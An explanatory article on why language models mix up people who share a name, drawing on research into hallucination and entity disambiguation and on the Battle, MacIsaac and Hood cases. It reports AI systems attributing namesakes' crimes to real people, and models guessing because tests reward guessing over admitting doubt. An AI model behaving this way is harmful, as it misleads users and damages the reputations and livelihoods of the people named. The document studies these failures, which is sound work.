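# How language models should handle uncertainty about which real person a name refers to

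## What can go wrong when a name fits more than one person?

Many people share their name with someone else, and the most common names belong to hundreds of thousands of people. Newspaper readers can usually tell which person a story is about from details such as the town, job title or photograph. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, have to do the same when a user asks about a person by name. When they get it wrong, they can attribute one person's crimes, job or history to another.

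A *mention* is a name as it appears in a question or document, and its *referent* is the real person it stands for. *Namesakes* are different people with the same or nearly the same name. If a user asks "Who is Edrik Vansholme?" (an invented name, like those in the other made-up examples below), the right answer depends on which Edrik Vansholme the user means. An *identifying detail*, such as an age, town, occupation or middle name, would narrow the possibilities, but many questions don't include one.

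### How a language model answers a "who is" question

A model can answer from its training alone. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, without developers entering facts one at a time. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models like Claude learn their own strategies from data, and that their developers do not understand most of what results. So the model has patterns that link names to other words, rather than a separate record for each person. These patterns are stronger for people who appear often in the text.

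A model may answer even when it has only weak patterns to go on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Such plausible falsehoods are usually called *hallucinations*. They argue that models hallucinate partly because most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that admits doubt. Guessing is not inevitable, though. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits that default.

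The other route is *retrieval*, in which a search fetches documents and the model then writes its answer with those documents in its input. AI overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, are a familiar example, and Google says more than a billion people use them. Google's *AI features and your website* describes a technique called "query fan-out", in which the system may run several related searches and build one response from the results.

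Retrieval gives the model more information, but a search for a name can return pages about anyone who has it. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, tested this with 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For every name, they fetched the five most relevant passages and asked a model to write a biography of "the person" using only those passages. Four of the five models they tested, all open models of that period, tended to combine several people into one life story. ChatGPT did much better, even in its early-2023 version.

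### How common shared names are

The 2010 U.S. census counted more than 2.4 million people with the surname Smith and 1.9 million with the surname Johnson. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026), 16% of men have one of the ten most common male first names, and a little under 8% of women have one of the ten most common female first names. The bureau counts first names and surnames separately, so its figures don't show how many people share a full name.

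A name can fit more than one person even when part of the birth date is known. Pettigrew and Komisarchik (2017), in *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly 'find' thousands of duplicate registrations*, took more than 150 million voter registration records, each with a unique combination of first name, last name and full date of birth. They then measured how often a randomly chosen voter matched somebody else when part of the date was hidden. The chance was 13.6% with the month and year of birth, 36.2% with only the year, and 58.6% with only the decade. Users who ask a chatbot about someone often reveal less than that. In the same data, 4,333 name combinations were each shared by at least 1,000 voters, and 12,553 voters were named Maria Rodriguez.

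People with the same name can also share a full date of birth. About three million pairs of vote records from the 2012 presidential election have the same first name, last name and date of birth. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated in *One Person, One Vote* that 97% of the votes in such pairs came from two different people.

Names in China are even more concentrated. Zhang Wei was the most common full name in the Ministry of Public Security's report for 2019, shared by 252,224 men and 42,058 women, according to CGTN's *Wang remains the most common surname in China* (2020). The ministry's report for 2020, which Huanqiu's *快看看你的姓名上榜了么* reproduces, found that five surnames cover 30.8% of the registered population. It also found that names with a one-character surname and a one-character given name rose from 7.6% of names in the 1960s to 27.6% in the 1990s, which increased the number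 of duplicates. In response, parents went back to three-character names, and the ministry now runs an online service for checking whether a name is already common.

The risk is probably higher in groups where more people share the same surnames. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in the 2020 US census, it took 334 surnames to cover a quarter of the White population, but only 50 for the Black population, 45 for the Asian population and 35 for the Hispanic population. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on earlier figures of the same kind in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an advisory opinion on companies that compile credit and background reports. It warned that matching records by name alone probably produces more errors for Hispanic, Asian and Black people.

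### Why private people are harder to tell apart

When famous people share a name, Wikipedia tells them apart by middle name where it can and otherwise by profession, according to *Entity Linking with people entity on Wikipedia* (2017). These labels help readers find the right one of two athletes with the same name. They also help software with *entity linking*, the task of matching a mention to the right entry in a list of known people, places or things.

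A school caretaker or a bookkeeper usually has no entry in a system's list of candidates. Researchers use the code NIL when a name refers to such an *unlisted person*. A system that must choose from its list will then be wrong every time. If the list includes a well-known person with that name, the mistake may look reasonable, since most people who type the name probably do mean the well-known person.

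A model is also more likely to fabricate information about a concept that is rare in its training text, a finding that *PhantomBench* (2026) treats as well established. Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nothing about a person's name or job predicts the date, and 364 of the possible dates are wrong. They show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts about a private person named in one local news story fall into this group, while a head of state's birthday appears on thousands of pages. Later training and retrieval can change the rate.

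### Three kinds of error

A model can merge two people who share a name. Suppose one Edrik Vansholme is a school caretaker in Lower Quenby, and another, who lives in Marrowgate, went to prison for arson. When a user asks about the caretaker, the model might reply that Edrik Vansholme of Lower Quenby works at a school and served four years for arson.

A model can also confuse people who don't share a name. Ilsabet Corrowby, a court reporter, covers the trial of a man who poisoned his business partner, and her byline appears on every article. When a user asks who she is, a model says she was convicted of poisoning her business partner. This is a *role swap*, in which the model gives one person in a story the role of another.

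Finally, a model tells a user that eleven customers sued Tamsel Okerwright, a real baker, over food poisoning. The model invented this story. There was no lawsuit, no other baker of that name, and no article the model could have taken it from.

The merged namesakes and the role swap are both cases of *conflation*, which means treating two people as one and attributing facts about one to the other. Somebody did commit the arson, and somebody did poison a business partner, but the claim about Okerwright is true of nobody, so there is no second person to confuse with the baker. *AI & Your Business* (2024), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, makes much the same distinction. It separates "libel by juxtaposition", where truthful information about two people appears together as though it concerned one, from "libel by hallucination", where the output is simply untrue, and illustrates each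 with a US lawsuit.

The distinction is clear in principle but often hard to apply. To show that an answer conflates two people, someone has to find the other person, and a failed search proves little. The arsonist may be as obscure as the caretaker, or the news story may have disappeared from the web after the model's developer collected it, and outsiders can rarely check the training text. A successful search can also mislead. The voter rolls list 12,553 people named Maria Rodriguez, so an accusation the model invented may well fit one of them by coincidence. A single answer can also contain both errors, such as a namesake's real conviction with an invented prison term added.

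Some clues help show whether a false claim comes from a namesake or was invented. If an answer includes links, a reader can check whether the pages are about the right person. Asking again also helps. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles and years, which looks like guesswork rather than details of someone else's career. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that repeats the same accusation ten times may be drawing on information about a real namesake, or it may have a strong tendency towards one invention.

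The distinction matters to the person concerned mostly because it determines what can repair the damage. An identifying detail can separate the two Vansholmes, but it doesn't help Okerwright, because the model had already identified the right baker.

### Doubt about the person and doubt about the facts

*Identity uncertainty* is doubt about which person a mention stands for. Doubt about what is true of that person is a separate matter. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, draw the line for questions of every sort: "denotational" uncertainty concerns what the question means, and "epistemic" uncertainty concerns the answer once the meaning is fixed. They express the relation in a formula:

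P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) · P(d | q)

Here q is the question, a is an answer, and d is one possible reading of the question, which in this case means one person the name could refer to. The sum runs over all the readings. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a user asking about Edrik Vansholme means the caretaker and a 40% chance that they mean the arsonist, and the model assigns a 99% probability to its account of what each man did. The answer "he is a school caretaker" then has a 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59%, chance of being right. Reading more about either man could add at most one percentage point. Learning that the user's Vansholme lives in Lower Quenby would remove nearly all the doubt.

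In the birthday question, by contrast, the full name Adam Tauman Kalai leaves little room for confusion about the person, but the model still did not have the date. In experiments mainly with Google's PaLM, a model from 2022, Cole and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers helped somewhat to spot missing knowledge but could not detect an ambiguous question. A model can therefore assign a high probability to a correct fact about the wrong person.

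The difference between the two kinds of doubt is clearest when every statement in a text is true. Chiang and Lee describe a biography of Dick Hanley, written by the model Llama-2-13b-chat, in which Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a figure from American football. FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, splits a text into single claims and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia. FActScore gave this biography 100%, though the man it describes never existed. Another biography in the study combined details from three namesakes and also scored 100%. Its score fell to 71% when all the claims had to be true of the same person.

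An answer can also be true of one person without making clear which one. In *AmbigDocs*, a test built from Wikipedia's lists of identical names, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) call a reply an "ambiguous answer" if it gives one valid answer without indicating whose it is, and a "merged answer" if it gives several without separating the people. They consider merged answers the most problematic. They are more lenient towards ambiguous answers, which can be useful when one person with the name is much better known than the rest. That leniency is more appropriate for questions about celebrities than for questions about a prospective tenant.

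### Why living people are a special case

A biography that mixes up people who share a name misinforms its reader. If its subject is alive, that person can also lose a job, a home or a reputation because of the mistake. Someone whom a chatbot describes as a violent criminal may have reason to fear strangers who believe the description.

Mistaken identity caused this kind of harm well before chatbots. Landlords and employers have turned applicants away because of a namesake's bad record, and in 2014 a US background screening company settled allegations that it had used names alone to report whether job applicants were on a sex offender registry. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in an opinion that matching by name alone was not accurate enough to meet the law's requirements for such companies. The bureau later withdrew the opinion along with 66 other guidance documents, all listed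 in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but the statute it interpreted is still in force.

Chatbots can make the same mistake for anyone who types in a name. In *Defamation in the AI Age*, the media lawyer Lambert (2025) imagines a reporter who asks an AI system about a college football player. The system describes the drunk-driving arrest of another player with the same name, and the reporter prints the reply. The first player loses a chance at a professional career and sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company. In many countries, living people can sue for defamation, meaning false statements that damage a reputation. In the European Union they can also demand that an organisation correct inaccurate personal data it holds about them.

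## What has happened to people whom AI systems confused with someone else?

Jeffery Battle, Ashley MacIsaac and Brian Hood all found that an AI system had attributed someone else's crimes to them. Battle and MacIsaac sued and Hood threatened to, but neither lawsuit produced a ruling on defamation. Much of the public information about these incidents therefore comes from the people who complained. Some of their claims have independent support, such as a journalist's search or an apology from a concert's organisers, but others remain allegations.

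### Jeffery Battle

Jeffery Battle is an Air Force veteran from Laurel, Maryland, who runs a business as "The Aerospace Professor". A different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle (spelled "-rey", not "-ery"), belonged to the "Portland Seven", a group of US citizens who tried to join the Taliban in Afghanistan after the September 11, 2001, attacks, according to the research project Knowing Machines.

In 2023, a search for "Jeffery Battle" on Microsoft's Bing could bring up a short AI-written summary above the results. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner reproduces the summary's text from the complaint in Battle's lawsuit. The summary introduced Battle as The Aerospace Professor, then attributed another man's crimes and prison sentence to him: "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". It listed the crimes as seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States, and added two more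 years for refusing to testify before a grand jury.

The error was joining two sentences that were each true of a different person. The word "However" made the second look like a qualification of the first, so a reader would naturally take both to be about one person. The second also used only the surname, which hid the difference in spelling.

A writer for Reason.com also ran the Bing search described in Battle's complaint and "at least sometimes" got a similar summary, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT-Powered Bing Sued for Libel Over Its AI-Induced Hallucinations*, which reproduces part of the report. That summary spelled the businessman's first name "Jeffrey", so even a reader who knew about the two spellings could not have relied on them.

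Bing combined the two men before the reader saw anything, whereas a list of links would have kept them separate. In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast episode *Large Libel Models*, the law professor Eugene Volokh says that someone using Google without AI might see one story about Jeffrey and another about Jeffery, and might realise that they were different people. A hurried reader could still confuse them, just as landlords and employers have confused people in background reports. But each page in a list keeps its own spelling, job title and life story, which the reader can use to tell the men apart.

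According to the complaint, Bing's summary carried a notice that AI had generated it from several online sources, and it linked to the Wikipedia page for Jeffrey Leon Battle. A careful reader who followed the link could have noticed the different first name and career, but others might have taken the page as confirmation because it described a man with almost the same name and the same convictions the summary listed.

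Battle alleged that the summary harmed him and his family professionally and personally. No court has tested that allegation, and the judge's summary of the facts mentions no specific job or client he lost. He sued on July 7, 2023, without a lawyer. He asked for $25 million, as Lambert reports, and for a remedy that would keep the false information out of Bing's results "in perpetuity". His claims included libel, negligence, product liability and assault, and covered Microsoft's chatbot Copilot as well as Bing.

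In *Jeffery Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), its only published opinion in the case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland addressed only whether Battle could sue there. The court decided that question based on his Microsoft account, which he had opened in December 2003. Microsoft requires account holders to accept its services agreement, which covers Bing and Copilot and sends nearly every dispute about them to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. The only exception the court noted was for intellectual property disputes.

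Microsoft also updates the agreement from time to time and makes users click "Next" before they can continue. Microsoft says Battle clicked the button on October 12, 2023, three months after he sued. Battle objected that Microsoft was imposing new arbitration terms after his complaint. Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby rejected the objection because the evidence showed that he had also accepted the earlier terms, whose arbitration clause was materially the same, and because he offered no evidence of fraud.

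On October 23, 2024, Griggsby ordered the two sides to arbitrate and put the lawsuit on hold. She denied Battle's request for an injunction as moot because his claims would now go to an arbitrator. She did not rule on whether Bing's summary was libellous. The order also depended on Battle being a Microsoft customer, because someone with the same complaint but no account would not have accepted the arbitration clause.

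No result of the arbitration has become public, and BCLP comments that "we may never know." Lambert, writing in 2025, found nothing in the court's docket to show whether the two sides had completed the arbitration.

### Ashley MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Cape Breton in Nova Scotia who has won a Juno, Canada's best-known music award, was due to play on December 19, 2025, at Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Its council cancelled the concert. Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him* quotes MacIsaac as saying that the chief wrote: "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions".

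People in the community had seen a Google AI overview that described MacIsaac as a sex offender, though he had no convictions for sex crimes. The National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reports that he later sued, alleging that the overview said he had been sentenced for sexual assault and for luring over the internet, and placed on a sex offender registry for 20 years.

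The news reports do not reproduce the full overview or give the exact search that produced it, and MacIsaac's own accounts of it differ slightly. Both include false convictions for sexual assault and luring. iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* reports that in December 2025 he also listed assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor. The lawsuit instead lists assault causing bodily harm. Google says its overviews change frequently, so people who searched at different times may have seen different versions.

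The record belonged to a man from Newfoundland with the same surname. MacIsaac said the false claims came from online articles about this man, and the National Post also attributes the offences to this man. Google has not publicly identified the articles. Its spokesperson said only that its features sometimes "misinterpret web content or miss some context".

The two men shared a surname but, as far as the reports show, not a first name, so the match was looser than in Battle's case. A check for other people called Ashley MacIsaac might have missed the problem. The other man's first name, his province or the musician's career would have been enough to tell them apart.

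The community's apology is the firmest evidence of what happened, since it came from the people who cancelled the concert. Godin quotes it at length in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation*. The council said that an "AI-assisted search" had "mistakenly associated you with offenses unrelated to you", called it a case of mistaken identity and regretted the harm to MacIsaac's "reputation and livelihood". The apology confirms both the cancellation and its cause, whereas in many similar cases the only evidence would be the complainant's word.

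Whether Google apologised is less clear. According to an early report in the Lethbridge Herald (2025), MacIsaac said that it had. A fuller report from the same news agency, published the same day, does not mention an apology. In his lawsuit, filed two months later, MacIsaac said that Google had never contacted him, apologised or admitted that the statements were false.

MacIsaac also told The Canadian Press in May 2026, in a report that the Canadian radio station CKOM carried, that he had feared for his safety when he went on stage a few days after learning of the overview. He worried that a border officer could have seen the claims and detained him. He speculated that the same misinformation had caused a concert in Mexico to be cancelled earlier in 2025, but offered no evidence.

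Sipekne'katik's apology did not immediately repair the damage. MacIsaac wanted to reschedule, but said the accurate information could not spread within a week because so many people had already shared the false version. He did not want to bring the community more unwelcome attention.

MacIsaac sued Google for at least $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. He argued that Google was responsible for the overview as its creator and operator, and that it knew or should have known that the system could return false information. He also argued that Google should have foreseen that others would repeat the statements. Google had not yet filed a response when Search Engine Journal reported on the case. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in the case, told the National Post that he hoped it would go to trial because it was a good case for establishing new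 law.

On July 29, 2026, MacIsaac's side filed a notice of discontinuance, ending the lawsuit before trial. CBC's *Musician Ashley MacIsaac ends lawsuit over Google AI summary* (2026) reported this on August 18. According to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026), the notice gives no reason and neither MacIsaac nor Google answered questions about it, so it is impossible to say whether they settled. MacIsaac's allegations against Google remain untested, although Sipekne'katik's apology independently supports his account of the cancelled concert.

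Google had removed the false statements by the time of the first news reports. But when the National Post checked in May 2026, overviews for searches that included MacIsaac's name mentioned the earlier errors. A search for the Newfoundland man's offences returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. These corrections are accurate and probably help people who saw the original claim, but they also introduce the association to people who had never heard of it.

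### Brian Hood

Brian Hood was the mayor of Hepburn Shire, north of Melbourne in Australia, when constituents began telling him that ChatGPT's answers described him as having been in prison for bribery. ChatGPT had falsely listed him among those found guilty in a bribery case involving Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, between 1999 and 2004. Hood had no namesake to be confused with. *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (Prakash, 2023) describes the error, drawing partly on a Reuters report.

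Hood did work at Note Printing Australia, but according to his lawyers, he was the whistleblower who reported the bribes, and nobody charged him with a crime. ChatGPT had the right man, company and scandal, but described him as one of the people he had exposed. This is a role swap, like the one in the invented case of the court reporter Ilsabet Corrowby.

The report omits the constituents' questions, ChatGPT's full answers, and whether any of the people actually found guilty went to prison. The prison term may therefore have come from a real offender's history, or ChatGPT may have invented it in addition to swapping the roles.

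An identifying detail could have separated the two Battles, but it would have done little for Hood. "The Brian Hood who worked at Note Printing Australia" describes him correctly, yet adding it to a prompt might have led ChatGPT to bring up the scandal again. A quick look at the sources might not have revealed the error about Hood either. In Battle's case, the Wikipedia page behind Bing's summary was another man's biography, so opening it could have exposed the mistake. But someone who looked up the bribery case could have found Hood's own name in the coverage, and would have had to read closely to learn what he did.

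Hood complained of a risk to his reputation rather than a specific loss. He worried that the false claim would spread, and his lawyer James Naughton said that reputation was central to an elected official's role. In late March 2023, Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and gave it 28 days to correct the errors or face a defamation lawsuit. OpenAI had reportedly not replied by April 5.

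Hood's threat to sue attracted attention because it could have led to the first known defamation case over ChatGPT's output. The 2023 report describes only a threat, and Search Engine Journal still described it that way in 2026, when it compared Hood's complaint with MacIsaac's. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) discusses the dispute under the heading "Brian Hood v. OpenAI", which reads like the name of a lawsuit.

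### How the people affected found out

MacIsaac learned about the overview from people who had already acted on it, and Hood heard about ChatGPT's answers from constituents. Knowing Machines reports that Battle discovered the summary that a search for his name produced, but does not explain why he looked or how long the summary had been appearing.

The subject of a false newspaper story can read it like anyone else, but a chatbot's answer usually goes only to the person who asked, and the person it describes is not notified. An AI overview can reach many more people, but its subject would see the error only by running the right search while the false version is appearing. Other people are therefore likely to see the error first, and the subject finds out only if one of them mentions it.

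Searching for your own name can help, but you may still miss an error. Bing produced the false summary of Battle only some of the time when the Reason.com writer tried it, and Google's overviews change. You would also need to try several systems and several phrasings. Even someone who finds an error may be unable to trace its effects. MacIsaac could suspect that the error was why he lost the concert in Mexico, but he could only guess what the organisers there had seen.

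All three men were also unusually likely to find out about the error. The mayor had constituents and the famous musician had concert organisers who could alert them, and Battle ran a business under a distinctive name. Other people may never find out, because a landlord who reads a false summary about an applicant can choose someone else without giving the reason. MacIsaac raised the same concern when he told the National Post that the larger question was whether Google had stopped this from happening to "Joe Smith or whoever else".

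The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the number of people affected. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, June 2026) counted only nine claims in US courts over allegedly defamatory AI output. The count includes claims that a system invented a story or exaggerated a real one, as well as Battle's claim that Bing had merged two people. It leaves out Hood and MacIsaac, whose complaints arose in other countries, and anyone who never learned what an AI system had said about them.

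## Why do language models merge different people?

The false summary of Jeffery Battle came from a search engine that had apparently found pages about two men. A model can also merge people without searching, because it learned about both under the same name in training. Role swaps, like the one that turned Brian Hood from a whistleblower into an offender, need a different explanation because they don't depend on a shared name.

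Researchers have tested many of the steps involved, but mostly with famous people, places or made-up facts. They did not examine the systems that produced the false statements about Battle, MacIsaac and Hood, so applying their findings to those cases is inference.

### When the model answers from training

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The name "Edrik Vansholme" becomes the same tokens in an article about the school caretaker as in one about the arsonist. In training, the model learns to predict the next token, so articles about both men affect what it predicts after the name. No label marks them as two people, so the model can distinguish them only by the surrounding words, such as "Lower Quenby" or "prison".

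A question like "Who is Edrik Vansholme?" leaves those words out. If forty articles covered the arson trial and one mentioned the caretaker, the most likely continuation describes the arsonist, even if the user lives in Lower Quenby and meant the caretaker.

Models seem to rely heavily on names to find facts. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, gave models one fact about a subject, such as an actor or tennis player, and asked them to pick out a second fact about the same subject. One version of the question included the name, and the other said only "the subject". Without the name, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on little-known actors fell from about 78% to 62%, and GPT-5.4's fell by about 21 percentage points. Claude still scored 98.5% on the best-known actors, so it could usually identify a famous person from a description. The questions without names are harder partly because the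 model first has to work out whom the description fits.

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied why models' answers tend to describe the better-documented subject. They trained models from scratch on artificial data, controlling how often each fact appeared. Each fact had a shared part, a distinctive part and an answer. For the two Vansholmes, the shared part would be the name, the distinctive part would be the town, and the answer would be "caretaker" or "arsonist". "Overshadowing" occurs when the prompt contains the rarer fact's distinctive part but the model gives the more common fact's answer. For example, given "Edrik Vansholme of Lower Quenby", the model would answer "arsonist" instead of "caretaker".

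They measured this with a ratio, R. It takes how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, which is an error, and divides that by how often it gives the common answer to the common prompt, which is correct. R followed a simple formula:

R = α log(P / P_c)

P is the number of times the common fact appears in training for each time the rare one does, and α and P_c are constants. Because the formula is logarithmic, R rises as much when P grows from 2 to 20 as when it grows from 10 to 100. Even a modest difference in news coverage could therefore matter.

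R also rose when the distinctive part made up a smaller share of the prompt. If the same holds for names, a model is more likely to overlook a single word like "Marrowgate" in a long question than a full description of the man. Among models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, larger ones also made the error more often. This trend may not hold for commercial chatbots, since ChatGPT merged namesakes much less often than the open models in Chiang and Lee's test.

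The artificial data consisted mainly of random tokens, so these experiments did not test people's names. But they show that a model can give false answers even when everything in its training data is true. Kalai and colleagues conclude from a mathematical analysis that the usual training objective leads to errors even if the text contains none. Removing false articles about the caretaker would not solve the problem if accurate articles about the arsonist caused it.

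A person's popularity on Wikipedia is a rough guide to how often they appeared in a model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often various entities appear in training text and found that the counts closely tracked their Wikipedia popularity.

### Whether a model keeps namesakes apart internally

A language model doesn't have to blend people who share a name. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each of its layers updates those numbers using the text up to that token. The same name can therefore have different numbers in different sentences.

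*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested how well those numbers separate the people, places and organisations that share a name. The test used about 165,000 English sentences from a dataset that already matched each name to the right entity. "Oxford", for example, could mean the city, the university, a town in Mississippi or a parliamentary constituency.

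The researchers recorded the numbers at the last token of each name. The five models they tested process text from left to right, so the numbers at a name's first appearance could not reflect the rest of the sentence. The researchers therefore entered every sentence twice and used the name's second appearance. They then reduced each list of numbers to 20 dimensions.

Next, they averaged the numbers for all mentions of each entity to find its centre, and assigned every mention to the nearest centre. They scored the resulting groups in two ways. *Purity* measures how far each group consists of mentions of a single entity. *Inverse purity* measures how many of an entity's mentions ended up in its own group. The two combine into one score:

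F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

A name is more ambiguous when it refers to several entities about equally often. The researchers calculated F1 at different levels of ambiguity and summarised the results as one number, where 1 means perfect separation. They also ran a reverse test of whether a model groups together different names for the same entity.

| Model | Shared names, before the first layer | Shared names, best layer | Different names for one entity, best layer |
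|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The improvement between the first two columns comes from context. Before the first layer of Llama-2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together, but by layer 8 they formed separate groups. The models' lead over chance is smaller than their scores suggest, because drawing new random numbers for every mention scored 0.67, a result the researchers attribute to coincidence. Giving every name one fixed set of random numbers scored 0.38.

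Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a model could use this separation. They copied the numbers for a mention into a question that asked Llama-2 13B which of two similar entities it referred to, such as San Diego or San Francisco. The model chose correctly up to about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It tended to be more accurate for entities with better-separated numbers, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.18.

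These results are encouraging for well-documented people whose names appear in informative sentences. They are less informative about the caretaker, because the researchers left out entities with fewer than five examples, which would exclude someone mentioned in one local news story. Their data also mixed people with places and organisations. When the researchers reduced the numbers to 20 dimensions, they used the correct labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. A high score therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to answer questions.

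The repeated sentences point to a further difficulty, which is that the model processes a name before any identifying detail that follows it. In "Who is Edrik Vansholme, the caretaker from Lower Quenby?", the numbers the model computes at the name can't reflect "the caretaker from Lower Quenby". The model can still combine the name and the detail at later tokens. Putting the detail first might help, although the study did not test this.

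### How a familiar name switches off "I don't know"

If a model has no facts about the caretaker, it should say so, but research on how models detect that a name is familiar suggests why it might not.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, examined Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into *features* that people can often interpret. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

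One feature was active almost only on known names, and another was active almost only on unknown ones. "LeBron James" activated the first. The made-up player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

The researchers then changed the features' strength to see whether this affected the answers. When they amplified the unknown-name feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions and also declined to answer about a well-known player. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown. It also increased attention to the name in later parts of the model, including the parts that retrieve facts about it. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

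*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which makes the model decline to speculate by default. When a user asks the model something, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, and familiar names suppress them.

When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could not find a definitive record of him as a sports figure. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features linked to his name suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". Artificially activating the known-name features while the model processed the Batkin question made it name a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

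A model can also recognize a name but lack the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write, but it replied to the same question about the less famous Josh Batson that it did not have reliable information. In the Karpathy case, several known-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

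Namesakes could cause the same failure. If the model recognizes the name "Edrik Vansholme" because of the arsonist, the name may suppress the "can't answer" features even when the user asks about the caretaker. The model would then answer with the arsonist's history or make something up. The known-name features in these studies respond to names that the model can recall facts about, but those facts may belong to someone other than the person the user means.

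That last step is an inference, because neither study tested people who share a name. Anthropic's researchers found only part of the mechanism. They had to change the features far more than normal to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline to answer a question about Jordan.

### When the model answers from search results

If a model searches before answering, the search itself can confuse two people. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called AmbER that includes 2,093 names shared by different people. One is Abe Lincoln, which can mean the US president or a trombonist. Every question contained enough information to identify the right person. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" refers to the trombonist, but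 a search system called BLINK ranked the president's page first.

All four systems that Chen and colleagues tested did better on the most popular person with each name. On ordinary questions, the best system, Bootleg, ranked the right page first 77% of the time for the most popular person and 59% for less popular people with the same name. For TF-IDF, a simpler method based on matching words, the figures were 28% and 7%. On 76% of questions about the less popular people, TF-IDF ranked a namesake's page above the right one. TF-IDF has no built-in preference for famous people, but the researchers suggest that famous people's longer Wikipedia pages may contain more matching words.

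In a small study, human participants chose the correct page out of three every time for names of people, while Bootleg did so 80% of the time. When the researchers gave a language model the correct page directly, the gap between popular and less popular people was fairly small, so most of the bias in this test came from the search.

Real searches can be harder, because a user may type only a name. Google's query fan-out might make this worse, because each additional search could return a page about someone else.

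The model then has to turn the pages into an answer. A request for one summary implies one subject, so the model may combine all the facts into a single life story. Chiang and Lee's instruction to write about "the person" also implied one subject. The same implication could explain the "However" in Bing's summary of Battle. This is plausible, but Chiang and Lee did not test the effect of the wording separately.

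MacIsaac's case doesn't fit AmbER as well, because AmbER tests matching names and he apparently shared only a surname with the other man. A search for "MacIsaac" and an east coast location could have returned articles about both men, but Google has not explained how its system combined them.

### Popularity bias in older and newer systems

The preference for well-known people also affected earlier systems that matched names to entries in a list. *Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced ShadowLink, a test made from short texts containing ambiguous names. For example, three leading systems chose the basketball player Michael Jordan when the text was about the well-known scientist of the same name, and adding related terms such as "machine learning" did not correct them.

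The best of eight systems scored only 0.35 out of 1 on entities that shared a name with a more common one, while people scored about 0.96 on a sample of texts that gave enough context. The systems did much better on obscure entities whose names were mostly unambiguous, so rarity alone does not explain the low scores. This suggests that a private person with a unique name is less likely to be confused with someone else than one who shares a name with a celebrity.

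Provatorova and colleagues also put each name into sentences that gave no useful clues, to see which entity each system chose by default. Most errors on the less common entities matched that default, so the systems had often ignored the context.

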